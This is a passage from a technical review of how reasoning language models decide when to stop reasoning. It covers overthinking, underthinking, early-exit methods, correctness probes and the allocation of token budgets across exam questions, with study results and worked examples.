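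The declines did not appear on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where models stayed accurate with extended reasoning, and were mostly absent from an older collection of tasks on which larger models are known to do worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* takes this to mean that long reasoning and large size cause different failures, and that the usual benchmarks miss the failures due to long reasoning. Its own tasks were designed to provoke the problem, so they show that long reasoning can do harm but provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

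Training can keep accuracy from falling during longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about sound, found that an untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated, with no clear benefit from length. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer made accuracy climb with length to 76.5 percent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 percent, which the model reached with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a couple of sentences.

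In the earlier edition of its guide, Anthropic warns that "max" effort on Opus 4.7, a newer model, can lead to overthinking on some tasks, including ones that require structured output. Anthropic offers this as advice, without a measured curve, but it has little reason to invent the problem because it charges by the token.

Evidence of this kind has to come from *imposing* a length. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried sampling answers until one fit within a token limit, and accuracy fell as the limit got looser. At the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries per answer. They suspect that a chain is often short because the model took a sound approach at once, and long because it made mistakes and had to backtrack. If so, the length didn't cause the errors, and cutting the long chains short wouldn't have corrected them.

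### What forced continuation can measure

When a cap ends the reasoning, the experimenter doesn't learn where the model would have stopped on its own. Blocking the closing marker is more informative, because the experimenter sees where the model tried to stop and can measure what it gains by continuing.

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy at the model's own stopping point and $A_m$ the accuracy after $m$ more tokens. At a price of $c$ per token, the model stopped too early if

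$$\frac{A_m - A_0}{m} > c.$$

s1-32B's largest gain on AIME was 6.7 points, which justifies about 1,300 extra tokens per problem at a penalty of 0.00005 per token. If appending "Wait" added more tokens than that, the penalty outweighed the gain in accuracy. If accuracy doesn't rise over the extra tokens tried, there is no evidence that the model stopped too early. This doesn't show that it stopped too late, because testing that requires the answers it would have given before it stopped.

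The measurement also depends on how the experimenter makes the model continue. On GPQA, blocking the marker twice without inserting anything lowered s1-32B's accuracy by 2.5 points, and inserting "Wait" raised it by 2. "Wait" implies that something is wrong, which the model's own text had not suggested. The experiment therefore measures the value of continuing after that particular cue. I'd want to see at least two or three different cues give the same result before concluding that a model stops too early.

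With that settled, comparing groups of questions could help tell the two rules apart. Under a marginal-value rule, the gain from one more token at the stopping point should be about equal to the minimum gain that justifies generating it. This should hold in every group where the model reasons at all, though accuracy may differ. Under an aspiration-level rule, accuracy at the stopping point should be about the same in every group, but the gain from one more token may differ. In the invented example, with that minimum set at 0.00005, the marginal-value rule stops at 95 percent accuracy on the quick question and 75 percent on the slow one, when the next token would add 0.00005 on either. An aspiration level of 95 percent stops at that accuracy on both, when the next token would add 0.00005 on the quick question and only 0.00001 on the slow one.

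s1-32B stopped at 50 percent accuracy on AIME, 58 on GPQA and 93 on MATH, so it wasn't holding its answers to a common standard of actual correctness. It might still have been holding them to a common standard of *apparent* correctness, if it was overconfident on the hard questions. Imitating examples in which nearly half the answers were wrong could well produce that.

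## Whether reasoning models stop once they have the answer

Blocking the closing marker can show that a reasoning model stopped too early. To find out whether a model stopped too late, researchers let it choose its own length and then search the finished reasoning for the point where it could already have answered. They call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after the answer has stopped improving. Most detailed studies use open models from 2024 and 2025 because the method requires the complete reasoning, which OpenAI, for example, did not release for its o-series.

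### Finding where the answer appears

*DyCon* (2026) has another language model read the reasoning and mark the first step that states the right answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) instead extracts a candidate answer after every sentence and checks it automatically. Both methods miss an answer that the model could have given but had not yet written down.

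An experimenter can test whether a model already has its answer by cutting off the reasoning after each step and making the model answer at once. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds the first step where this trial answer matches the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeats the trial at each cut and takes the earliest point with the highest share of right answers. A stricter standard requires the answer to stay the same. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes Dynasor-CoT, a system that prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and stops it once several answers in a row agree.

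These definitions can give very different amounts of waste for the same reasoning. In this invented example, the right answer is 15.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial answer | 8 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Share right over many trials | 10% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The right answer first appears at step 2 of 10, which makes 80 percent of the steps look redundant. The figure falls to 60 percent if we count from step 4, when the answer becomes stable, and to 30 percent if we count from step 7, when the share of right answers peaks. Even 30 percent can be too high if there are few trials per cut. With four trials, a cut that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time gives four right answers about two times in three, so the earliest cut with the highest score may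 have reached it by chance.

All these measurements also rely on hindsight. At step 2 the model had a right answer, but stopping there would have been a mistake because only half of its attempts would have produced that answer.

### Thirteen solutions to two plus three

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) was the first large study of the problem. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, gave the answer after 39 tokens but kept writing until it reached 901. The response contained 13 separate solutions, including checks in binary and Roman numerals.

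Another model then split responses to three sets of problems, from elementary school sums (ASDIV) to competition questions (MATH), into separate solutions. The last column gives the share of tokens written up to the first right answer. Responses that never reach a right answer count as zero, so the true share is slightly higher.

| Problems | Model | Solutions per response | Tokens | Share up to first right answer |
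|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% |
| MATH | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% |

Among responses that contained the right answer at all, the first solution already had it in more than 92 percent of cases.

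Measurements from 2026 were similar. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer, across five models and five benchmarks. In *DyCon*, the right answer typically appeared in the first third to half of the reasoning, though this varied widely between questions. These models don't stop at the first right answer, but they shouldn't be expected to, given the hindsight problem. Whether a model could tell at the time that it was done is a harder question.

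### Reading correctness from the model's state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a signal in the model's internal numbers. They collected reasoning from six open models on mathematics and logic problems and cut it wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer in each piece and judged whether it was right. Zhang and colleagues then took the last layer's numbers at the end of the piece, $e$, and trained a small probe to predict the judgement:

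$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many of the probes they selected did without the middle layer, so a weighted sum of the state was enough.

For an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 84 percent of the time on MATH and 67 percent of the time on logic puzzles. Guessing would give 50 percent. The probe's probabilities on MATH were off by only about 3 percentage points on average, but when Zhang and colleagues applied the MATH probe to the harder AIME problems, the average error was 28 points. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore not correspond to the same chance of being right on both sets of problems.

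The probes are less impressive when judged by plain accuracy. The highest accuracy for this model on MATH was 79 percent, but about 77 percent of the model's intermediate answers were correct, so labeling every answer correct would have scored almost as well.

The probe was still good enough to save tokens. Zhang and colleagues cut the Llama model's reasoning on MATH at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19 percent of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6 percent. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24 percent, with accuracy at 88.2 percent. Stopping every question after the same number of attempts was much less accurate, at about 82.5 percent for a length where the probe gave 87.4 percent.

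### Information the model may not use

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use that information. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. A probe learns whatever predicts the label, which could include signs that the question is easy, and whether the model produces the closing marker may depend on something else.

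The saving also does not show that the model ignores the signal. With the threshold at 0.9, the model had on average written 81 percent of its reasoning by the stopping point. A model that used the signal but stopped only at 99 percent confidence could also write the remaining 19 percent. A more direct test would compare how likely the closing marker is after answers with high and low scores. Even a clear difference could be a coincidence, so the experimenter should also change the state in the direction that the probe reads and see whether the closing marker becomes more likely.

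The survey *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible causes of late stopping, both taken from earlier work. A model may underrate its own correct steps and keep checking them, or it may continue even though it has produced a right answer. An aspiration-level rule with a pessimistic estimate would produce the first pattern. The second would mean the estimate doesn't control stopping. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites some evidence for the second. Models sometimes ignore an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer supplied by the user and start reasoning again.

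### Stopping on a confident trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, get their signal from the model's own output, without training a probe. Budget forcing inserts "Wait" to make a model continue. Dynamic Early Exit treats a "Wait" that the model writes itself as a chance to stop. The program replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer and measures the model's confidence in the $n$ tokens of that trial answer:

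$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_v\, p_i(v)\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. If $C$ exceeds 0.95, the program ends the reasoning. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and lets the model carry on from where it was.

$C$ is a per-token average, not the probability that the whole answer is right. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 give a $C$ of 0.956, which passes, although the model assigns the whole answer a probability of only 0.87.

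The method made reasoning 19.1 to 80.1 percent shorter on average, depending on the model and the kind of task, and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 percent, across 11 models. Some of the averages:

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy at its own length | Accuracy with early exit | Length compared with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Mathematics and science | 64.2% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Mathematics and science | 82.8% | 83.7% | 57.1% |
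| QwQ 32B | Mathematics and science | 82.6% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Programming | 47.7% | 48.0% | 19.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Programming | 64.0% | 65.5% | 36.1% |

The largest saving and the largest gain in accuracy belong to the same small model, but on different tasks. On programming it wrote 80 percent less and gained 0.3 points. On mathematics and science it wrote 38 percent less and gained 5. (Two of QwQ's baseline lengths match those of the other models to the token, which looks like a copying error, so its saving is less certain.)

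Neither stopping rule easily explains why the model kept reasoning when stopping earlier made it right more often. Under the marginal-value rule, it should have stopped even with no penalty for using more tokens, because the extra reasoning lowered accuracy on average. Under an aspiration-level rule, it should have stopped at the better set of answers. An aspiration level above 0.95 could explain why it continued, but accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues raised their own threshold too far, so more reasoning would take such a model further from its standard. Dynamic Early Exit also stops the model using only information available at the time, whereas the studies that look for the first right answer rely on hindsight.

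A model could still be following one of the rules with bad estimates, for instance by overrating what another check will achieve. Part of the gain also probably comes from avoiding the length limit. The 7-billion-weight model scored 29.8 percent on GPQA Diamond when it skipped its reasoning, but only 23.7 percent at its own length, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, probably because many of its responses hit the limit without an answer. Yang and colleagues found larger gains in accuracy under tighter limits, and they show a response that was right in its first step and then checked itself until it reached the limit. Such a response did fail to stop, but the extra reasoning didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

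The accuracy gain from early exit can disappear when a strong model has a large token budget. With early exit, the full DeepSeek-R1 made one more error on each of two mathematics test sets. Qwen3 14B lost 2.5 points of accuracy on GPQA Diamond while cutting its reasoning by 60 percent.

*Think or Not?* (2025) got similar results with a similar rule, which ends the reasoning once the entropy over the possible answers is low enough. On QwQ-32B, this removed 50.8 percent of the tokens over six benchmarks and raised average accuracy by 1.1 percent. The entropy usually fell by less with each reasoning step, but on a set of true-or-false logic problems it rose before it fell. A rule that stopped as soon as a step failed to reduce entropy would have ended the reasoning too early on those problems.

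### Leaving a good line too soon

Reasoning models also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a promising approach too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In one response, QwQ-32B-Preview started with an approach that could have solved the problem, dropped it after 411 tokens, tried 24 others, and guessed a wrong answer after 7,681 tokens.

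A response like this involves two kinds of stopping decision. The model gives up each approach too early, which makes the whole response too long. On the AIME 2024 problems, wrong responses from two reasoning models had on average 225 percent more tokens than right ones and 418 percent more switches of approach. Harder problems would produce that pattern by themselves, but Wang and colleagues also compared responses to the same problem, where difficulty is constant. Picking the shortest of eight responses from DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy from 73.7 to 82.6 percent.

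Their best-known figure, that over 70 percent of wrong responses contain at least one correct line of thought, is weaker than it sounds. Two language models that had seen the right answer judged whether each line could lead to it. In a test on 90 problems, this procedure accepted 18 percent of wrong lines as correct. If errors were independent at that rate, 70 percent of responses with six lines, all wrong, would be counted as containing a correct one.

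Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. This cut the odds of the model writing one of these words about twentyfold. The accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3 to 44.1 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 2.7 points, and DeepSeek-R1 itself gained 1.0, which may be chance. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea did not help.

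So at least one model was leaving lines of thought that were worth pursuing, as a program that looks only one step ahead would.

### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, varied difficulty by changing the size of puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. The researchers tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave these two up to 64,000 tokens, and sampled 25 responses at each size.

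On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning first got longer, but it got shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, with most of the token budget unused.

Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental limit on reasoning models. It looks more sensible as stopping behaviour, because stopping early on the largest puzzles fits the marginal-value rule if the models couldn't have solved them with the remaining tokens. Two findings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit the rule less well. When it failed, it often settled on a wrong answer early and used further tokens on it. On small puzzles, it often found the solution and then went on to explore wrong ones.

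In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that the collapse comes mostly from the design of the experiment. One objection is plainly right if the mathematical result Lawsen cites applies, because the river puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure.

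Another objection is that the answers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for 12 disks (41,000 tokens) but not 13 (82,000). However, Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. He now suggests that models abbreviate long lists even when they have room to finish them, and he quotes one that stopped early to avoid making its answer too long. When he asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list the moves, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that a model could carry out the moves.

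Occasional errors could also make accuracy collapse suddenly. With one error per thousand tokens and no corrections, a model would write the 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk solution correctly only 8 percent of the time. That would explain the fall in accuracy, but not why the reasoning got shorter.

If Lawsen is right about abbreviation, the models stopped because of the length of the output, and the result is little evidence of how they judge their answers. It does suggest that something like a penalty on tokens affects when they stop, even though nobody stated one.

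### Questions that no reasoning can answer

The impossible river puzzles could have served as the test with noise from the first section. Lawsen writes that models received zero for recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he shows no responses in which a model recognized this. A simpler version of the test removes a fact from an ordinary question. More reasoning can't answer "Anna bought apples for six dollars. How many did she buy?" because the question omits the price of an apple.

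In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote much longer responses when a question was missing a premise than when it was complete. Ordinary language models replied briefly and were quicker to point out the problem. Graves's network, by contrast with the reasoning models, spent no extra steps on the digits of ID numbers that it couldn't predict.

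Long responses to questions a model cannot answer suggest that it reasons until it reaches an aspiration level. A model following the marginal-value rule would give such responses only if it kept expecting the next attempt to help. It may well expect this if all its training questions had answers, because it would never have been rewarded for saying that a question had none.

The test can distinguish between the two rules only when the model's response is long. A brief response to a question with a missing premise would fit both rules, because "the question can't be answered" is itself a satisfactory reply, and a model with an aspiration level could stop as soon as it was confident of that.

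### What a second check is worth

The usual defence of long reasoning is that the steps that seem wasted are checking the answer. If a model's first answer is right 80 percent of the time and the model can't identify the right ones without checking, then checking may well be worthwhile, even though four out of five checks will look redundant in hindsight.

How much a check is worth depends on how sure the model already is. The calculation for repeated "Wait"s in the previous section, where a check spoils a share $a$ of right answers and corrects a share $b$ of wrong ones, needs only a price added. If the current answer is right with probability $p$, a check of $m$ tokens at a price of $c$ per token is worth

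$$b\,(1-p) - a\,p - cm.$$

The table assumes that a check uses 400 tokens, corrects 30 percent of wrong answers, and changes 1 percent of right answers to wrong ones, and that each token carries a penalty of 0.00005.

| Chance of being right before the check | Change in accuracy | Value after the price |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +8.3 points | +6.3 points |
| 90% | +2.1 points | +0.1 points |
| 95% | +0.6 points | −1.4 points |
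| 99% | −0.7 points | −2.7 points |

At this price the model should check any answer that is less than about 90 percent likely to be right. If tokens were free, that threshold would rise to 97 percent, above which checking would do more harm than good. This may be why accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues set their threshold too high. They also found that early exit corrected more answers than it spoiled, so further reasoning lowered overall accuracy on answers the model was already confident of.

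The first study is weaker evidence of wasted computation than it seems. On elementary sums, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 455 tokens after its first solution. At the same rate of tokens per point of accuracy, those tokens are worth writing if they raise accuracy by 2.3 points, and the later solutions could have been the first to reach the right answer in up to 8 percent of cases. But Chen and colleagues also trained the model on its own responses with the redundant solutions removed, keeping some reflection. On MATH, its responses became 48.6 percent shorter and accuracy held up. Zhang and colleagues' result also suggests that the extra tokens are unnecessary, since the 19 percent of tokens that remained after the probe's score passed 0.9 did not change accuracy.

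Chen and colleagues found that the second solution in a response often repeats the method of the first, so it is unlikely to expose a mistake in that method. The third more often uses a new method, while later ones again tend to repeat earlier methods.

The models also check most on easy problems, where checking helps least. On the two easiest levels of MATH, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 3.7 solutions per problem, compared with 3.0 on the two hardest, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4.6 compared with 3.9. Checks on easy problems are shorter, with QwQ's solutions averaging about 210 tokens on elementary sums and 750 on MATH. But ordinary models that write a single solution already get about 96 percent of the elementary sums right, and at that accuracy the check in the table would add only 0.2 points, even ignoring the tokens it uses.

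## Whether reasoning models respond to stakes, prices and shared budgets

The first section proposed changing the stakes or the price of computation to tell the two stopping rules apart. For the marginal-value rule, the invented questions from earlier sections show how large the effect should be. Suppose a right answer is worth $v$ points, the chance of having it after $n$ tokens is $1-e^{-n/k}$, and each token costs $c$ points. The best place to stop is then

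$$n = k \ln\frac{v}{ck},$$

as long as this is positive. Doubling the points adds about $0.69k$ tokens, which is 3,500 for the slow question with $k = 5{,}000$. Halving the price adds the same number. A model that stops at a fixed chance of being right would not move in either case.

A prompt can state in a few words how many points a question is worth, but a price per token is harder to convey because models are bad at counting their own tokens. Most experiments therefore create the price indirectly, by giving the model a single budget for several questions.

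### The price inside a shared budget

A hypothetical exam has four questions and a budget of 10,000 tokens. The model can solve each question, but only if it spends the number of tokens listed for that question in the table.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 3,000 | 1.33 |

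A model that works in order solves question 1 and scores 8 points, but its remaining 2,000 tokens aren't enough to finish any other question. A model that skips question 1 solves the other three with exactly 10,000 tokens and scores 15. Question 1 is solvable and carries the most points, but the tokens it uses would earn more points on the other questions.

The model can reach the same plan by putting a price on tokens instead of comparing whole plans. At 1.1 points per 1,000 tokens, question 1 costs 8.8 points and returns 8, so the model should skip it. The other three cost 3.3, 4.4 and 3.3 points and each returns more than it costs, so the model should answer them. If the budget rose to 18,000 tokens, all four questions would fit and the price would fall to zero. If question 1 were worth 20 points, the best plan would be to solve it and skip the rest.

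Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, put this in general form. For each input $x$, the best amount of computation $b$ is the one that maximizes

$$\mathrm{Acc}(x,b) - \lambda\, C(b),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the chance of a right answer, $C$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is one price for all inputs, like the price behind a batch's computing budget in early exit. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the total computation, so a simple search finds the price that fits the budget.

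When questions are all or nothing, sometimes no price recovers the exact best plan, contrary to what Zhai and colleagues claim. In the example with 9,000 tokens, the best plan is to answer questions 2 and 3, for 11 points, but any price low enough to include question 3 also includes question 4. The loss is small when there are hundreds of questions.

### Exams with visible points

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models exams of this kind, 50 each with 5, 10 and 20 mathematics problems. The prompt contained all the problems with their points, the token budget and an instruction to maximize the total score. The model then wrote one continuous chain of reasoning, working on the problems in any order, until it finished or hit the limit. A follow-up request, which didn't count towards the budget, collected the answers.

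They tested five open-weight models (two trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and three Qwen3 models) and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. To find out what determined how many tokens each question received, they ranked the questions by tokens and correlated that ranking with rankings by position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations with position control for difficulty, and those with difficulty control for position.

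| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Solving order and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Later questions got fewer tokens, and a question's point value, set at random from 1 to 15, hardly affected how many it got. In the five-question exams, the correlation between points and tokens was zero, but this is weak evidence. The open models worked on 80 percent of the questions in those exams, so even a good plan may have had few to skip. Points should matter most in the 20-question exams, but the correlation there was still only 0.11. It came entirely from the open models, which averaged 0.16, while the two DeepSeek-V4 models averaged −0.01.

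As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions the open models worked on fell from 80 to 40 percent. In the longest exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on 23 percent and Pro on 29 percent. The best plan in the example above also skips a question, so whether low coverage is a mistake depends on which questions the models reached.

Fan and colleagues checked this by treating the exam as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fit the most valuable set of items into a limited space. They first gave each model every question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens, and recorded how many it used. A question's value density was its points divided by those tokens, or zero if the model got it wrong. They then compared the $k$ questions a model worked on in an exam with the $k$ questions of highest density and with the first $k$ in the exam.

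In 10-question exams with randomly assigned points and the easiest questions first, the overlap was 59 percent with the densest questions, the same as chance, and 76 percent with the earliest questions. The models also spent 32 percent of their tokens on questions they had failed even with a much larger token budget.

This last figure relies on a single separate attempt per question, and a model can't determine in advance which questions it will fail. The overlap may also be somewhat too low, because a question counted as worked on only if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in two separate passages. A model that solved a very easy question in one passage of 150 tokens therefore got no credit for choosing it. The token counts are also approximate, because Fan and colleagues assigned all the text between two markers such as "Q3:" and "Q4:" to the earlier question.

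The pattern was stronger on an exam about the output of short Python programs, with a budget big enough for roughly three typical solutions. Solving order matched the questions' position almost perfectly (0.99), and the correlation between tokens and points was 0.02.

Either of two stopping rules would produce these results. A model might work on each question until it is confident enough in its answer, then move to the next. Or it might stop when the expected benefit of another token falls below a fixed threshold, without raising that threshold when other questions remain. The exams therefore provide little evidence about which rule operates within a question, but they do show that models rarely shorten their work on one question to save tokens for the others.

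### Where the points did matter

Fan and colleagues conclude that the models are insensitive to value, but one of their comparisons suggests an exception. They presented the same exams with the hardest questions first and changed only the point values. The table gives the correlation between solving order and position, averaged over the three exam lengths.

| Model | Hard questions worth more | All worth the same | Easy questions worth more |
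|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

When the valuable questions came last, four of the five models departed much further from the printed order, and Qwen3 32B tended to work backwards. The questions, their order and the weights were the same in all three columns, so the points must have made the difference, unless it is noise, which is hard to rule out because the correlations have no margins of error. Perhaps a steady rise in points along the exam is easier to act on than a random scatter. It may also be easier to leave a question that is both hard and nearly worthless.

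The stronger models did worse here. When easy questions are worth more, the best approach is to answer them first. The DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order, so their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points when the easy questions came at the back of the exam instead of the front. Most of the open models scored about the same in both orders.

### Asking for a plan

One simple remedy is to tell the model to plan. Telling open models that questions differ in difficulty and that they should allocate their budget wisely raised their coverage of 20-question exams from 40 to 54 percent. A hint that they could skip questions raised coverage by 5 percentage points, and a hint to recheck answers did not help. But planning spread the tokens more evenly without directing them to the valuable questions, and the open models' correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16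 to 0.08.

Dividing the budget evenly between questions can improve scores. Fan and colleagues also ran each question separately with an equal share of the budget. In exams with 5 questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 points higher with the shared budget than with equal shares. With 20 questions, they scored an average of 5.0 points lower with the shared budget, and all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from having 20 problems in one prompt, since the equal-share runs had only one question per prompt.

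Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested planning by itself. Each of 20 models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models, received about 30 problems at a time and had to commit to which to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The total budget was half the tokens the model had needed to answer all of them earlier. They scored each plan against those recorded answers, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best possible plan with perfect foresight.

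The plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget counted and −0.60, well below random order, when the allocations were binding. The binding rule is harsh because a problem that takes 1,000 tokens but is allotted 900 uses up those 900 and scores nothing. Still, keeping each plan's selection and order but dividing its budget equally recovered 57 percent of the gap between the two scores, so the models' own estimates were worse than no estimates. Allocation also failed on sets containing only problems the model had solved before.

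In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made every problem worth one point so that the points wouldn't hint at the difficulty. Their results show that a wider range of models are poor at predicting how much computation a problem will take, but with equal points they can't show whether models respond to stakes.

### Training a model to skip

Reasoning models are usually rewarded for answers to single questions, where tokens used on one question don't reduce the number left for another. This training does little to teach them to share a budget well. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to divide a token budget among the three mathematics problems in an exam, answered in a fixed order. Generation stopped when the model reached the total limit, which was 1,024 tokens in training.

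Before each problem, the model writes a tag predicting whether its solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512. A fourth tag skips the problem. The model first learned the tags by imitating examples, in which problems it had persistently failed carried the skip tag. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which gave one point for each problem where the answer was right and the tag matched the actual length. Skipping a problem scores no points, so it can raise the total score only by saving tokens for later problems.

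Zhao and colleagues also tried training without tags, rewarding only right answers under the same limit. The table shows average scores out of 3 on exams with the harder problems first.

| Training | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Reward for right answers | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Tags, then reward for right answers with matching tags | 1.12 | 0.93 |

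The tags didn't help at the token limit used in training. A shared limit and a reward for the total score were enough, without a stated price. The tags did help at 512 tokens, a limit not used in training, possibly because the model had learned to predict lengths that it could compare with a new budget.

Only part of the improvement comes from better allocation. At 512 tokens, the score rose by 0.78 with hard problems first and by 0.53 (from 0.55 to 1.08) with easy problems first, an order that hardly penalizes a model for working straight through. So about two thirds of the gain with hard problems first probably reflects shorter or better solutions in general. The task also allows a shortcut, because the problems came from three sources of very different difficulty (school exercises, MATH and the AIME competition), and a model this small could do well by skipping anything that looks like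 an AIME problem.

Training can also teach a model to give up on a single question. The previous section described reasoning models that wrote longest when a question lacked a necessary fact. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Across several models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the penalty shortened reasoning by 44 percent on average and made the models better at declining to answer.

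Zhai and colleagues leave the language model as it is and train a separate classifier to divide the computation. It reads simple features of a question, such as its length, and decides whether to sample 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers and take a majority vote. The training labels come from the formula with $\lambda$, so the price is explicit. On 200 MATH questions with DeepSeek-V3 and at most two samples per question on average, this raised accuracy from 51.7 percent with two samples each to 56.2 percent. Perfect knowledge of how each question responds to more samples would have given 57.1 percent. (The largest improvement they report, 12.8 percent, compares an average of 2.6 samples with a baseline that used only two. Against a random allocation averaging three, it is 7.6 percent.)

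Training can make a system respond to a shared budget, either inside a small model or in a program around a larger one. Neither experiment varied how much a right answer was worth. Multiplying accuracy by points would let the formula of Zhai and colleagues handle questions with unequal points, but it is an open question whether a reasoning model trained on such exams would learn to use the points.

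### Raising the stakes of one question

Experiments that change the reward, the price or the deadline for a single question are scarce, and those that exist are small or indirect.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people respond to stakes. They gave participants questions worth different numbers of points, with matching bonus payments. The 83 participants whose data they analysed took about 13 percent longer on high-value questions than on questions with no stated value, and were somewhat more accurate on high-value questions than on low-value ones. The same work compared people with language models on unanswerable questions, but not on how they responded to points.

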